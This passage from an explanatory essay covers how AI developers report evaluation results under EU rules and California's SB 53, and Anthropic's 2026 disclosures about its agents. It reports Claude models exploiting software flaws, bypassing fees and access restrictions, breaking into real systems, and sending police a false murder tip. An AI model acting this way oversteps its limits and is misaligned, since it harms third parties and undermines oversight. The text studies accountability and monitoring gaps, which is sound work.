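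Random samples are much better evidence than examples the company picks, but five samples can miss less common problems. They have a 97% chance of revealing a problem that affects half of the outputs, but only a 67% chance if it affects a fifth and 23% if it affects one in twenty.

The company also draws the samples itself. If a fifth of the outputs show a problem, five random samples will all look clean 33% of the time, so a dishonest company would need about three draws to get a clean set, and nothing in that set would reveal the earlier draws. The AI Office could prevent this by having the company commit to a numbered list of all outputs before the Office chooses which ones to sample. But the list would cover only one run of the evaluation, so a company that had run it ten times could submit the list from the best run.

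The AI Office can check a suspicious result by requesting documents and conducting its own evaluations. The public sees at most a summary of the report. Companies can also refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta announced in July 2025 that it would, but the AI Act's duties still apply to them.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public statements. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time they release a new model, these companies must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and states how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

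A summary leaves the company largely free to choose which results to report, because SB 53 does not require it to disclose the number of evaluation runs, their traces or a random sample. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that reported its best run out of fifty as typical might break that rule, but someone would first have to find out about the other forty-nine runs.

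A company has to report an individual event to the state only if it is a "critical safety incident". The deadline is 15 days after the company discovers the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company can avoid having to report an incident by not searching its logs for it.

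The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A penalty deters a host that cares only about money if

$$d\times F>G$$

where $d$ is the chance of discovery, $F$ is the penalty and $G$ is what the host gains by hiding the result. With a 5% chance of discovery, a $1 million penalty costs the host $50,000 on average, which is small beside the sales that a successful model can bring in. SB 53 increases the chance of discovery by protecting employees who report certain dangers and by letting members of the public report incidents. An employee who knows about a withheld run may be the only independent record of it.

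### Anthropic's disclosures about its own agents

Developers sometimes publish unfavourable runs without an obvious legal duty to do so. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In some cases a model had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it had got around a fee or an access restriction. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

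In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited purchases, logins and anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions". The model reached a page about the murder and used its form to report seeing somebody who matched "the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

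The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The logs had contained the event all along, but a complete record helps only once somebody reads it. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

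SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. Anthropic presented the publication as part of an effort to be open about what its models do in testing. The company revealed something embarrassing that the police had not noticed for almost three months.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, after Anthropic called, the police found the submission among their website's stored tips and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The website's record independently confirmed the submission and showed what happened to the tip afterwards, which Anthropic's logs could not show.

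No one could tell from the site's record how many other pages the model had visited or how many other forms it had submitted. Even with that record, the police did not suspect an AI model until Anthropic told them. To check whether Anthropic had disclosed every submission, an auditor would need Anthropic's list of the sites its agents had reached and would have to compare each site's records with Anthropic's logs. The auditor would miss any site left off that list unless its owner could recognise Anthropic's traffic.

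Outsiders can't begin such a comparison from the October report, because Anthropic did not name the organisations involved. It gave two good reasons, that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. But it notified each government agency involved, so those agencies can search their own records.

An earlier investigation shows that a developer can miss cases even when it is looking for them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August because they had to gather material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and they found a fourth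 incident in that set.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic considered the October cases much less severe than the break-ins. The search's declared scope excluded milder events, so the September result did not show that nothing else had gone wrong.

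Outside testers can measure how often a model misbehaves, which a developer's selection of cases cannot show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise and published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Because the total includes the runs without such actions, it gives a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. AISI made the runs itself, so Anthropic had no opportunity to leave any out. The rate applies only to that exercise, in which AISI had turned on internet access and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.
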